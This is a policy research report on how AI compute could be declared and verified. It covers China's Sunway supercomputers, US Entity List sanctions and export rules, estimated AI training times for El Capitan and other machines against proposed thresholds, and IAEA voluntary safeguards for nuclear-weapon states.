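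LineShine has both published research and an official entry, so it can serve as a test of the method used for OceanLight. The largest applications that Dongarra describes ran on 20,480 nodes, which Tom's Hardware gives as the size of the machine. But the official entry lists 13,789,440 cores, or 22,680 nodes at 608 cores each. Each node has a peak of 120.6 trillion operations per second, so the total is 2.735 exaflop/s, almost the same as TOP500's 2.736. An analyst using only the applications would have calculated 2.47 exaflop/s, about 10% too low. The method works well, but it measures only the part of a machine that researchers used for a publication, so OceanLight may also have more nodes than anyone has reported using.

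### What China's own list leaves out

China has a national ranking of its 100 fastest computers. Data Center Dynamics found that the 2024 edition had no new entries since 2023 and no exascale machines, so OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and the supposed third system were all missing. An unnamed machine at an unnamed supercomputing centre ranked first, with a benchmark speed of 487.94 petaflop/s and 15,974,400 cores.

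Dividing the unnamed machine's core count by 390, the number of cores in OceanLight's processor, gives exactly 40,960, which is also the number of nodes in TaihuLight. The machine is therefore very probably a Sunway system with OceanLight's processors. Its peak would be 566 petaflop/s, which would put its benchmark result at a plausible 86% of peak. It could be a separate machine or a section of OceanLight that the operators tested on its own. The core count doesn't show which, so an analyst adding up China's capacity could easily count the same processors twice.

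The 2025 list seems to have had the same leader. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* reports that LineShine leads the 2026 list and is 4.5 times as fast as the 2025 leader, which puts the 2025 leader at 488 petaflop/s. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 must therefore still have been missing from the list in 2025, four years after the press first described them.

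LineShine's appearance has not led to wider disclosure. China had 173 machines on the TOP500 in mid-2022 and 63 in November 2024. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*. Apart from LineShine, the November 2026 edition includes no big system from China (TOP500, 2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* highlights a smaller newcomer, a cloud system from the state-owned operator China Telecom, for combining Hygon processors with accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese chip maker.

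### AI training on Sunway machines

The best-known AI experiment on OceanLight is *BaGuaLu*, published in 2022. It used over 37 million cores across about 95,000 nodes, nearly nine tenths as many as the quantum simulation used. The team trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) at more than one exaflop/s in mixed precision, and reported that the machine could train one with 174 trillion. By comparison, the Llama model on Livermore's classified network has 70 billion.

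The South China Morning Post reported that the scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. It called the model as sophisticated as a human brain because the brain has a similar number of synapses. That overstates the result. A machine can train a model if the model fits in its memory and the training steps run, but producing a useful model also takes a great many of those steps on a large body of data.

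The claim about memory is believable. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 174 trillion parameters would need 2.8 petabytes, and 95,000 nodes with 96 gigabytes each have 9.1 petabytes together. But *BaGuaLu* used a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of input passes through only a small part of the model. The parameter count of such a model is a poor guide to how much computation went into it, and an even poorer guide to how well it works.

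Most of the other published AI work on OceanLight is closer to the surrogate models at the American laboratories. *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) used a neural network to represent a quantum system with far too many possible states to list. It also noted that the software on the new Sunway had improved greatly, especially for AI. *TensorMD* used machine learning to predict the forces between atoms, which would otherwise require a slow quantum calculation. According to Dongarra, researchers have used LineShine to train models of this kind with billions of parameters.

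These experiments show that Chinese teams can spread neural network training across most of an exascale machine without using GPUs. They don't show whether anyone has trained a leading language model on OceanLight.

### What a paper cannot reveal

OceanLight's existence is beyond reasonable doubt, because several research teams describe the same processor and have used the machine for quite different problems. Its minimum size is almost as certain. If China signed an agreement and left OceanLight off its compute declaration, or declared only half its nodes, other states could cite Chinese scientists' own work as evidence that the declaration was wrong. They would have a weaker case for Tianhe-3, because the evidence for its speed is what Kahaner heard.

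Outsiders cannot learn the total number of machines from papers. In 2021 Data Center Dynamics mentioned several systems of a few hundred petaflop/s that were either running in secret or about to start, and in 2024 it repeated a 2022 estimate that China had up to ten more exascale machines in development. No publication can confirm such reports until someone uses one of these machines for open research and is allowed to describe it. A count based on papers also goes out of date. The number of nodes, 107,520 in 2021, could have risen or fallen since then, and a later paper might repeat the old figure.

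Papers also don't show how a machine spends most of its time. The Next Platform described the applications in the prize entries as cherry-picked, and a record-breaking run can be short. OceanLight's run in response to Google took about five minutes. Judged by the work published from its open months, El Capitan would look like a tool for studying fusion and airflow. OceanLight could similarly divide its time between open science and secret work. If the China Academy of Engineering Physics has a large machine that has always been on a closed network, there may be no papers about it.

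## Why are Chinese supercomputing institutions on the US Entity List, and how does that affect disclosure?

American trade law may be one reason why Chinese operators say so little about their largest machines. The US Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It includes the academy that designs China's nuclear warheads, the main developers of its exascale machines and seven of its national supercomputing centres. American officials based one company's listing partly on its public statements about its customers. A state that declared its computers truthfully might therefore help a rival choose whom to sanction next.

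### How a body gets on the list, and off it

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997). The bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the list, but a committee decides who is on it. The bureau says the committee's members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The Energy Department, which has its own nuclear weapons supercomputers, therefore helps decide which Chinese supercomputing institutions to list. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

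The legal test for listing is fairly easy to meet. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organization has acted, or is at significant risk of acting, against American national security or foreign policy interests. An organization can also be listed for obstructing an end-use check, in which American officials find out where exported goods went, or because a foreign government persistently refuses to arrange such checks. Secrecy can therefore itself lead to listing.

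Institutions get no warning before they are added to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that an institution with notice could speed up its purchases or set up new aliases. After the listing, nobody may send it the goods named in its entry without a licence, whether they ship from the United States, a third country or elsewhere in China. For the supercomputing institutions, those goods are everything covered by American export rules. The entry also specifies whether officials review licence applications case by case or with a presumption of denial.

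To get off the list, an organization must write to the committee's chair and show that it has stopped the activity in question and is unlikely to resume it. The 2015 notice includes the removal of a German company called SATCO, but that was a case of mistaken identity. An unrelated firm with the same name had complained that the listing was hurting it.

### The listings and their grounds

| Year | Bodies | Stated ground | Licence applications |
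|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | China Academy of Engineering Physics and its institutes | None in the notice | Not stated |
| 2015 | NUDT; national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Nuclear: machines "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| 2019 | Sugon; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military users, ownership and mission | Presumption of denial |
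| 2019 | Higon and two chip companies in Chengdu | Ownership ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
| 2021 | National centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | General: support for the military "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The academy entered the list together with Russia's two nuclear weapons institutes and nuclear sites in India, Israel and Pakistan. Its entry included a computing centre near Mianyang, in Sichuan, and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing. According to a Bureau of Export Administration fact sheet, the general reason for such listings was the risk that goods would reach prohibited weapons programmes. RFE/RL reported that the director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against proliferation, complained that the list came too late because some of the organisations had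 already acquired supercomputers.

The 2015 listing is the one most clearly based on nuclear work. The committee found that NUDT, a military university, had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at the three centres. It did not publish its evidence for the nuclear work or explain which calculations the machines had done. Exports to NUDT and the centres became subject to case-by-case review, a milder penalty than the presumption of denial that the same notice applied to a Pakistani motor business accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The University of Georgia's *Export Control*, a copy of the list that cites a notice from June 2020, still shows case-by-case review for the Guangzhou centre.

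By 2019 the stated concern had widened from nuclear weapons to the armed forces in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three leaders of China's exascale programme, and described Jiangnan as owned by a research institute of the People's Liberation Army. Its evidence against Sugon was that the company had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers. The notice listed the three other companies because of who owned them and did not accuse them of any conduct of their own. It also tightened NUDT's entry to a presumption of denial, after officials found that the university had bought goods under another name and at four unlisted addresses.

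The 2021 listings give the vaguest grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven bodies, which is that they had bought American goods for activities that support China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. It does not specify whether the Wuxi centre, for example, was listed for nuclear work, other military work or both. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, argued more broadly in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities* (2021) that supercomputers are vital to perhaps almost all modern weapons. That reasoning would justify restricting nearly any large computer that a military organisation can use.

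The most recent additions concern AI chips. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department was holding back to avoid tension with Beijing. The department had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six affiliates over fears that they were diverting AI accelerators to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

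### The October 2022 supercomputer rule

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, so an exporter could still supply a Chinese supercomputer whose owner was not listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) closed much of that gap by requiring a licence for a range of chips, computers and components when the supplier knows they will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The bureau's stated reasons included nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and surveillance.

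The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less (about 1,180 cubic metres, or roughly a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high). The space limit presumably excludes ordinary data centres, which can reach the same total with processors spread through a large building. OceanLight meets the definition many times over. If each of its cabinets holds 1,024 nodes, eight cabinets would be enough to qualify. The definition does not cover the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers mostly use, but the bureau controlled AI chips separately in the same document.

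The bureau expected only five extra licence applications a year from the new end-use controls, compared with 1,600 from the controls on advanced chips. Few exporters were probably still trying to supply Chinese supercomputers openly, since most known operators were already on the Entity List.

The same document added a "footnote 4" to the entries of 28 Chinese bodies already on the list, including all seven national centres, NUDT, Sugon and Jiangnan. The footnote extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Officials argued that ordinary export controls could not reach these bodies' suppliers, because factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with American designs and software.

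The Bureau of Industry and Security soon extended the supercomputer rule to Macau because goods could pass through the territory to mainland China, as its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records. By February 2025, the rule applied to all countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* also allows case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. American exporters could use this provision more often as China's own processors improve.

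### Did sanctions push China to make its own processors?

Entity List restrictions probably pushed NUDT toward Chinese processors. NUDT built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors but used Chinese ones for Tianhe-3, which it finished six years after its listing. Hygon's loss of its partnership with AMD also fits this explanation.

The Sunway machines fit this pattern less well. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) credits the Jiangnan institute with the core chips of Sunway TaihuLight, which led the TOP500 in 2016, three years before Jiangnan's listing. Processors take years to design, so that work very likely began before the 2015 listings. China already wanted its own chips, and sanctions made foreign ones harder to buy.

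Chinese institutions that design their own chips are still exposed to US export controls through the chips' manufacturer. If the factory is abroad and uses American technology, footnote 4 of the Entity List may require it to get a licence before supplying a listed customer. Disclosing who made the chips can therefore be more sensitive than disclosing the machine's speed.

### Did fear of sanctions end the TOP500 entries?

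The timing gives some support to Dongarra's suggestion that an official first place might provoke more American restrictions. In 2019, the year the committee listed Sugon and Jiangnan, the two leading Chinese entries disappeared before publication. The Sugon case also showed that American officials read what Chinese developers publish. But Dongarra was making an informed guess about other people's motives.

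Other evidence suggests that sanctions are at most part of the explanation. The Wuxi centre took first place with TaihuLight a year after the 2015 listings, and Chinese entries declined over several years after the 2021 listings instead of stopping at once. Fear of being listed also cannot explain why the Tianjin centre, on the list since 2015, submitted nothing when Tianhe-3 was finished, although it may have feared tighter terms like those that followed in 2022. China's own ranking also omitted the exascale machines, perhaps as a precaution against American readers or because of military secrecy.

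LineShine is the hardest case for the theory to explain. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for five years when it submitted the machine in June 2026 and took first place. The centre may have decided that it had little left to lose, or that a machine built on Chinese processors was safe to disclose. It also submitted the machine during the long pause in new listings that Reuters described.

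The centre was less open about who else had worked on LineShine. Dongarra names only one other developer, the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the 2021 notice lists as an alias of the national centre, so the United States had already sanctioned every developer he names. Perhaps the unnamed partners are companies that are not on the Entity List and want to stay off it.

### How China has responded

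CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, called Sugon and Jiangnan "new victims" in 2019. China's official responses to American trade lists in general are better documented than its responses to the supercomputing entries. In April 2025, China's commerce ministry added 11 American entities to its own unreliable entity list, barring them from trade with China and new investment there, but it has since suspended those measures under a trade truce (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). In June 2026, the ministry cut off exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. It presented this as a response to the expansion of the American list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List (Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)).

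Beijing has had more success through bargaining. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted an Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed bodies. Their stakes would be added together, so the rule would cover a company in which one listed shareholder holds 30% and another holds 20%, an example given in the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The United States agreed to suspend the rule if China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by only two months.

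### What a truthful declaration could cost

No agreement yet requires a compute declaration, so the effect of these rules on one can only be inferred. But a full declaration would contain much the same details that American officials use to apply the rules. Entries on the Entity List include street addresses, and in some cases the bureau can list an address without naming anyone who uses it. If a declaration showed a capacity above 100 petaflop/s in a compact enough machine, suppliers would know that the 2022 rule applied, even if the owner had never been listed. If a university centre declared that 5% of its machine's time went to military research, the committee could treat that as it treated Sugon's statements about its customers. Officials could also use the name of a chip to identify its designer, and perhaps the factory that made it.

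The Wuxi and Tianjin centres would lose little by declaring their machines, because they already need a licence for everything that the American rules cover. An unlisted operator, or an unlisted company that supplies a listed one, would risk far more. Other states also know least about these machines and companies, so the threat of sanctions would discourage the most informative declarations. Similarly, if the United States named the suppliers to its weapons laboratories, China could cut off their access to rare earths or other dual-use goods.

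A civilian centre might gain from declaring. If inspectors confirmed that it did no military work, it would have better evidence for a removal request than it could produce alone. Every department on the committee would still have to agree to the removal.

A promise not to base trade measures on declared data would be hard to enforce, because American officials could attribute a new listing to intelligence they cannot publish, and China could not check. Sending declarations to an international body instead of rival governments would help only if the body kept them confidential. A ban on new sanctions against declared sites would be easier to monitor, since listings are public, but it would let a weapons laboratory protect itself from further restrictions by declaring its computers. Washington would be reluctant to accept that, although it has already held back listings and suspended a rule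 for a trade truce. Because a state cannot take back a site's address once a rival has it, protection for declared data would have to last much longer than those concessions.

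## How much AI training could these machines do?

A rival has more reason to worry about an undeclared machine at a weapons laboratory if the machine could train a large model. Published specifications allow a rough estimate of how large. El Capitan could do as much training in less than a day as MIRI's draft agreement would allow in a single run, but it has only about 3% of the capacity of the largest company site.

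### The calculation for El Capitan

The length of a training run is the total arithmetic divided by the speed at which the machine actually does it:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. The peak speed has to be for the precision used in training, which is 16 bits below.

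Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 MI300A accelerators in El Capitan. The manufacturer's data sheet (AMD, 2025) gives each a peak of 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The sheet also gives a figure twice as high, but it applies only to matrices in which many of the entries are zero. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume an average utilisation of 40% when they estimate how large a machine a known training run needed.

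Multiplying these gives El Capitan a peak of 4.37 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and a working speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At the working speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 15.9 hours, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6.6 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 125 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, would take 331 days.

Small errors in the specifications barely change these times. With round figures of 44,000 chips and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the shortest and longest become 15.8 hours and 329 days. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* (2025) counts 43,808 accelerators, which would add less than 2% to the times.

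Utilisation is much less certain, because chips rarely reach their advertised peak even in ideal conditions. In tests of matrix multiplication alone, *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured at most 565 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an MI300A, or 58% of AMD's figure. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of language model training on government supercomputers, found that Frontier, an older AMD machine at Oak Ridge, reached 65% of its advertised peak. Nvidia chips on two other machines reached 82% and 90%. If El Capitan achieved 40% of the measured peak instead of the advertised one, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 28 hours and 5 × 10²⁶ about 19 months.

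El Capitan's own mixed-precision benchmark result is more encouraging, at 16.7 exaflop/s, or 38% of its 16-bit peak, although the benchmark is only a proxy for training. An estimate of 16 to 28 hours for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run therefore seems fair.

Switching to 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed but might not halve these times. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* found that the lower precision made a language model's training step only 1.15 times as fast, because the chip spent so much time converting numbers between formats.

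### The Chinese machines and the smaller American ones

The same method works for OceanLight. According to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, its 107,520 processors each have a 16-bit peak of 55.296 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the machine would take 4.9 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5.1 days with the lower count of 102,400 processors.

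That is probably optimistic for a large language model. *BaGuaLu* reports just over one exaflop/s on about 95,000 nodes, or about 19% of their 16-bit peak. At one exaflop/s, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 11.6 days and 5 × 10²⁶ takes nearly 16 years.

The best starting point for estimating LineShine's training speed is its mixed-precision score of 7.92 exaflop/s. El Capitan's score on this test is close to its estimated training speed. If the same were true of LineShine, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours and 5 × 10²⁶ in two years, which would make it a much stronger AI machine than OceanLight. But this is little more than a guess, because LineShine and El Capitan have very different processors.

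Nobody can yet do the calculation for Mission or Vision, because neither Los Alamos nor its suppliers have published the number of GPUs. But Los Alamos National Laboratory expects each Rubin GPU to have over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's GPUs, which are close to H100s. If so, about 3,700 Rubin GPUs would match El Capitan, and the 144 in Starlight, the first part of Mission, would equal more than 1,700 H100s. The laboratory does not specify the precision behind its 12-fold figure. If it compared the new chip's fastest format with a slower one on the old chip, the advantage at 16 bits would be smaller.

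The table covers the machines with published chip counts and assumes 40% utilisation of their peak 16-bit performance. It includes Matrix (a small unclassified cluster at Livermore with 112 H100s) and a group of 16 H100s for comparison.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| Matrix | 112 | 261 days | 7 years | 358 years |
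| Venado | About 2,560 | 11 days | 114 days | 16 years |
| OceanLight | About 6,000 | 4.9 days | 49 days | 6.7 years |
| El Capitan | About 44,200 | 16 hours | 6.6 days | 331 days |

### Which machines cross which thresholds

Some proposed limits apply to machines and others to training runs, and MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) includes both. It would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

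All four supercomputers in the table exceed the limit for clusters, El Capitan by a factor of about 2,800 and even Matrix by a factor of seven. If the "over 12 times" figure holds at 16 bits, two of the Rubin GPUs on order for Los Alamos would be enough to exceed the limit. Venado, OceanLight and El Capitan also have the equivalent of the thousands of chips that a frontier developer needs, but Matrix does not.

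Any computer can reach a FLOP threshold if it runs for long enough, so the time it takes matters in practice. If the limit is a year, all four machines could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and all but Matrix could reach 10²⁵, a figure that also appears in the EU's AI Act. Only El Capitan could reach 5 × 10²⁶, and it would have to do almost nothing else for eleven months. It could reach 10²², where the approval requirement starts, in about ten minutes.

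These times depend on the assumed precision and utilisation. If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a 2025 book on superintelligence, calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with five years in the table. The website's figure is lower because it assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. No plausible assumptions would bring El Capitan near the lower thresholds, but Matrix could cross a one-year limit if its utilisation fell below about 29%.

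### Compared with company sites

El Capitan is much smaller than the largest commercial data centres. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 1.019 million and the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle with 818,000.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit speeds for these estimates, so El Capitan's capacity must be calculated the same way. It comes to about 44,100 H100-equivalents, almost the same as at 16 bits, because an MI300A is nearly as fast as an H100 at both precisions. Colossus 2 is about 33 times as large. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five days, whereas El Capitan would take about five and a half months. The five-day figure assumes that all the chips at Colossus 2 can work on one job, but Epoch AI warns that the buildings at a site may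 not be networked together.

OceanLight's result depends much more on the unit. It has about 6,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, but if its processors are no faster at 8 bits, it has only about 3,000 by Epoch AI's method, or 0.2% of Colossus 2. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count these processors as AI chips, since they are mainly general-purpose. They included the machine because it supports 16-bit arithmetic and was among the ten most powerful AI supercomputers of its time.

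China also has company sites larger than its known state machines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. That would be around 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's present size, more than twice El Capitan's capacity and over 30 times OceanLight's.

The public share of AI supercomputer capacity has fallen quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned less than 40% of the capacity in their data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, with the rest under mixed ownership. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but they probably cover governments better than companies, so the true public share may be lower. In March 2025, El Capitan was the largest known public machine and had 22% of the capacity of the leading company system,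 an earlier Colossus. Less than two years later, it has 3% of the capacity of the largest site. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, El Capitan will have less than 1% of the largest site's capacity in about 11 months.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. El Capitan has about 0.2% of that total. According to a TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at that time.

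If an agreement covered only the very largest training projects, most of the relevant capacity would be in company data centres. Under an agreement with MIRI's thresholds, however, the laboratories could not be treated as minor exceptions, because El Capitan is small only compared with sites that would already be monitored. If those sites stopped training, an unmonitored El Capitan could be one of the most powerful machines still able to train a model in secret.

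### What would slow a real training run

The calculation assumes that El Capitan does nothing but train AI, but it is used mainly for weapons simulation. If AI training got a tenth of the machine's time, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a week, 10²⁵ about two months, and 5 × 10²⁶ about nine years. Weapons work is therefore a serious obstacle to a frontier-sized run, but it would leave enough time for a run that exceeds the MIRI limit.

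The formula also counts only the final run, but developers first do many smaller experiments to choose the model's design and data. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, not counting these experiments. A laboratory that planned a 331-day run on El Capitan would have no such spare capacity on that machine.

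Memory capacity is unlikely to limit training. El Capitan has about 6.1 petabytes, enough for some 380 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. Moving data in and out of memory is a bigger problem, and Liu and colleagues call OceanLight's memory "relatively modest" for its computing power. At 16-bit precision, though, OceanLight is no worse than El Capitan in this respect. Each OceanLight processor can do about 180 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, compared with about 185 for El Capitan's MI300A. Both machines need software that uses each number many times before fetching the next.

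The network between chips probably matters more. Large models are too big for one accelerator, so developers spread them over many, which must exchange results at every step. According to AMD, an MI300A can exchange up to 384 gigabytes per second with the other three in its node but only 50 with the rest of the machine. On OceanLight, the links out of a group of nodes have only three sixteenths of the capacity of the links inside it, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*. A team would have to divide the model so that most of the traffic stayed within a node or group of nodes.

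Software for training AI on these machines exists, at least for the American ones. *Democratizing AI* describes an open-source program for training language models on supercomputers with Nvidia or AMD chips. Its speed tests ran for only ten training steps each, which is enough to measure how fast a machine can train but gives little evidence of whether it could keep going for months.

### Running and fine-tuning finished models

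A laboratory can get a capable model without doing a large training run. Venado would take about 16 years to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, yet it already runs OpenAI's o3.

Fine-tuning, in which a laboratory continues training a finished model on its own data, also needs little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Livermore's Llama, on a billion tokens of weapons documents would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Matrix could do this in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored, would take about 18 hours, although the job would barely fit in their memory. The job would also use less than a twentieth of the 10²² FLOP at which a training run needs approval.

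## How do the nuclear-weapon states keep national security sites out of IAEA safeguards?

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect only sites that they have listed themselves. The agency checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The United States leaves out any site that it considers to be of direct national security significance, and it can remove a listed site by notifying the agency.

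### Why the five owe no safeguards

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to detect and deter such diversion. They include accounts of nuclear material, declarations about facilities, inspections and surveillance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). These states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards exist to check that promise. The five nuclear-weapon states did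 not make it and would not break it by moving plutonium from a power station to a weapons plant, so the treaty does not require them to accept any safeguards.

Kerr and Nikitin note that the agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, permit the IAEA to visit military facilities for safeguards work.

### Why they volunteered

The first offers to accept safeguards were a concession to industrial competitors. In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community objected that only states without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspections. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear plants and learn trade secrets while American plants ran undisturbed. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts the dispute in *Agreement Between The United States of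 America and The International Atomic Energy*, its edition of the American safeguards agreement.

President Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by promising that the IAEA could apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the two offers, which helped bring the main industrial countries into the treaty.

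The offers were meant to put an American fuel factory under the same burden as a German one. They were never meant to limit American weapons, so the exclusion cost the other side little of what it had asked for. (An AI agreement that restricted the nuclear-weapon states themselves would have a different purpose.)

The other states gave different reasons. The Soviet Union presented its offer as an act of good will that would encourage more countries to join the treaty and accept safeguards, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). China announced in 1985 that it would offer to place some of its civilian installations under safeguards. It had joined the IAEA the year before but was not yet a party to the treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the offer as part of China's commitment to preventing proliferation.

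Inspecting every eligible facility in the United States and Britain would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many of them as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed, and the IAEA adopted those criteria when its board approved the American agreement in 1976.

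### What each state offered

The resulting arrangement between the IAEA and a nuclear-weapon state is called a voluntary offer agreement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all five nuclear-weapon states have one, and safeguards apply only to the material and facilities each state has submitted. The last column of the table covers the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that expands what a state declares and where inspectors may go.

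| State | First agreement in force | What it offered | What stays outside | Additional Protocol measures offered in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All nuclear activities without direct national security significance | Sites that Washington links to national security | All, with a national security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | 1978 | Similar to the American offer | Sites that London links to national security | Those for activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, including visits |
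| France | 1981 | Material and facilities that Paris submits | Everything else | Similar to the British offer |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1985 | Several power stations and research reactors | Everything that Moscow does not designate | Those for activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, without visits |
| China | 1989 | Some civilian installations | Everything that Beijing does not submit | Similar to the Russian offer |

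The British date comes from the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) and the Chinese one from the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). Britain replaced its agreement when it left Euratom, the European nuclear body, which was also a party to the agreement.

Article 1 of the American agreement opens all facilities to safeguards, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The Soviet Union accepted safeguards only in peaceful facilities "to be designated by the Soviet Union". If Washington left an ordinary commercial reactor off its list, other states could cite the text and ask what the reactor had to do with national security. They could not use the Soviet text to make the same objection to Moscow.

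In both cases, however, the state draws up the list and the IAEA chooses from it which sites to inspect. Both governments may add or remove facilities as they see fit. To remove one that the IAEA has selected, the government must give advance notice stating the date and the amount and composition of the nuclear material inside. It need not give a reason, and in exceptional circumstances it can skip the advance notice. Both may also withdraw nuclear material from a listed site after notifying the IAEA. The United States can send it to an unlisted facility, and the agreement does not limit what happens to it there.

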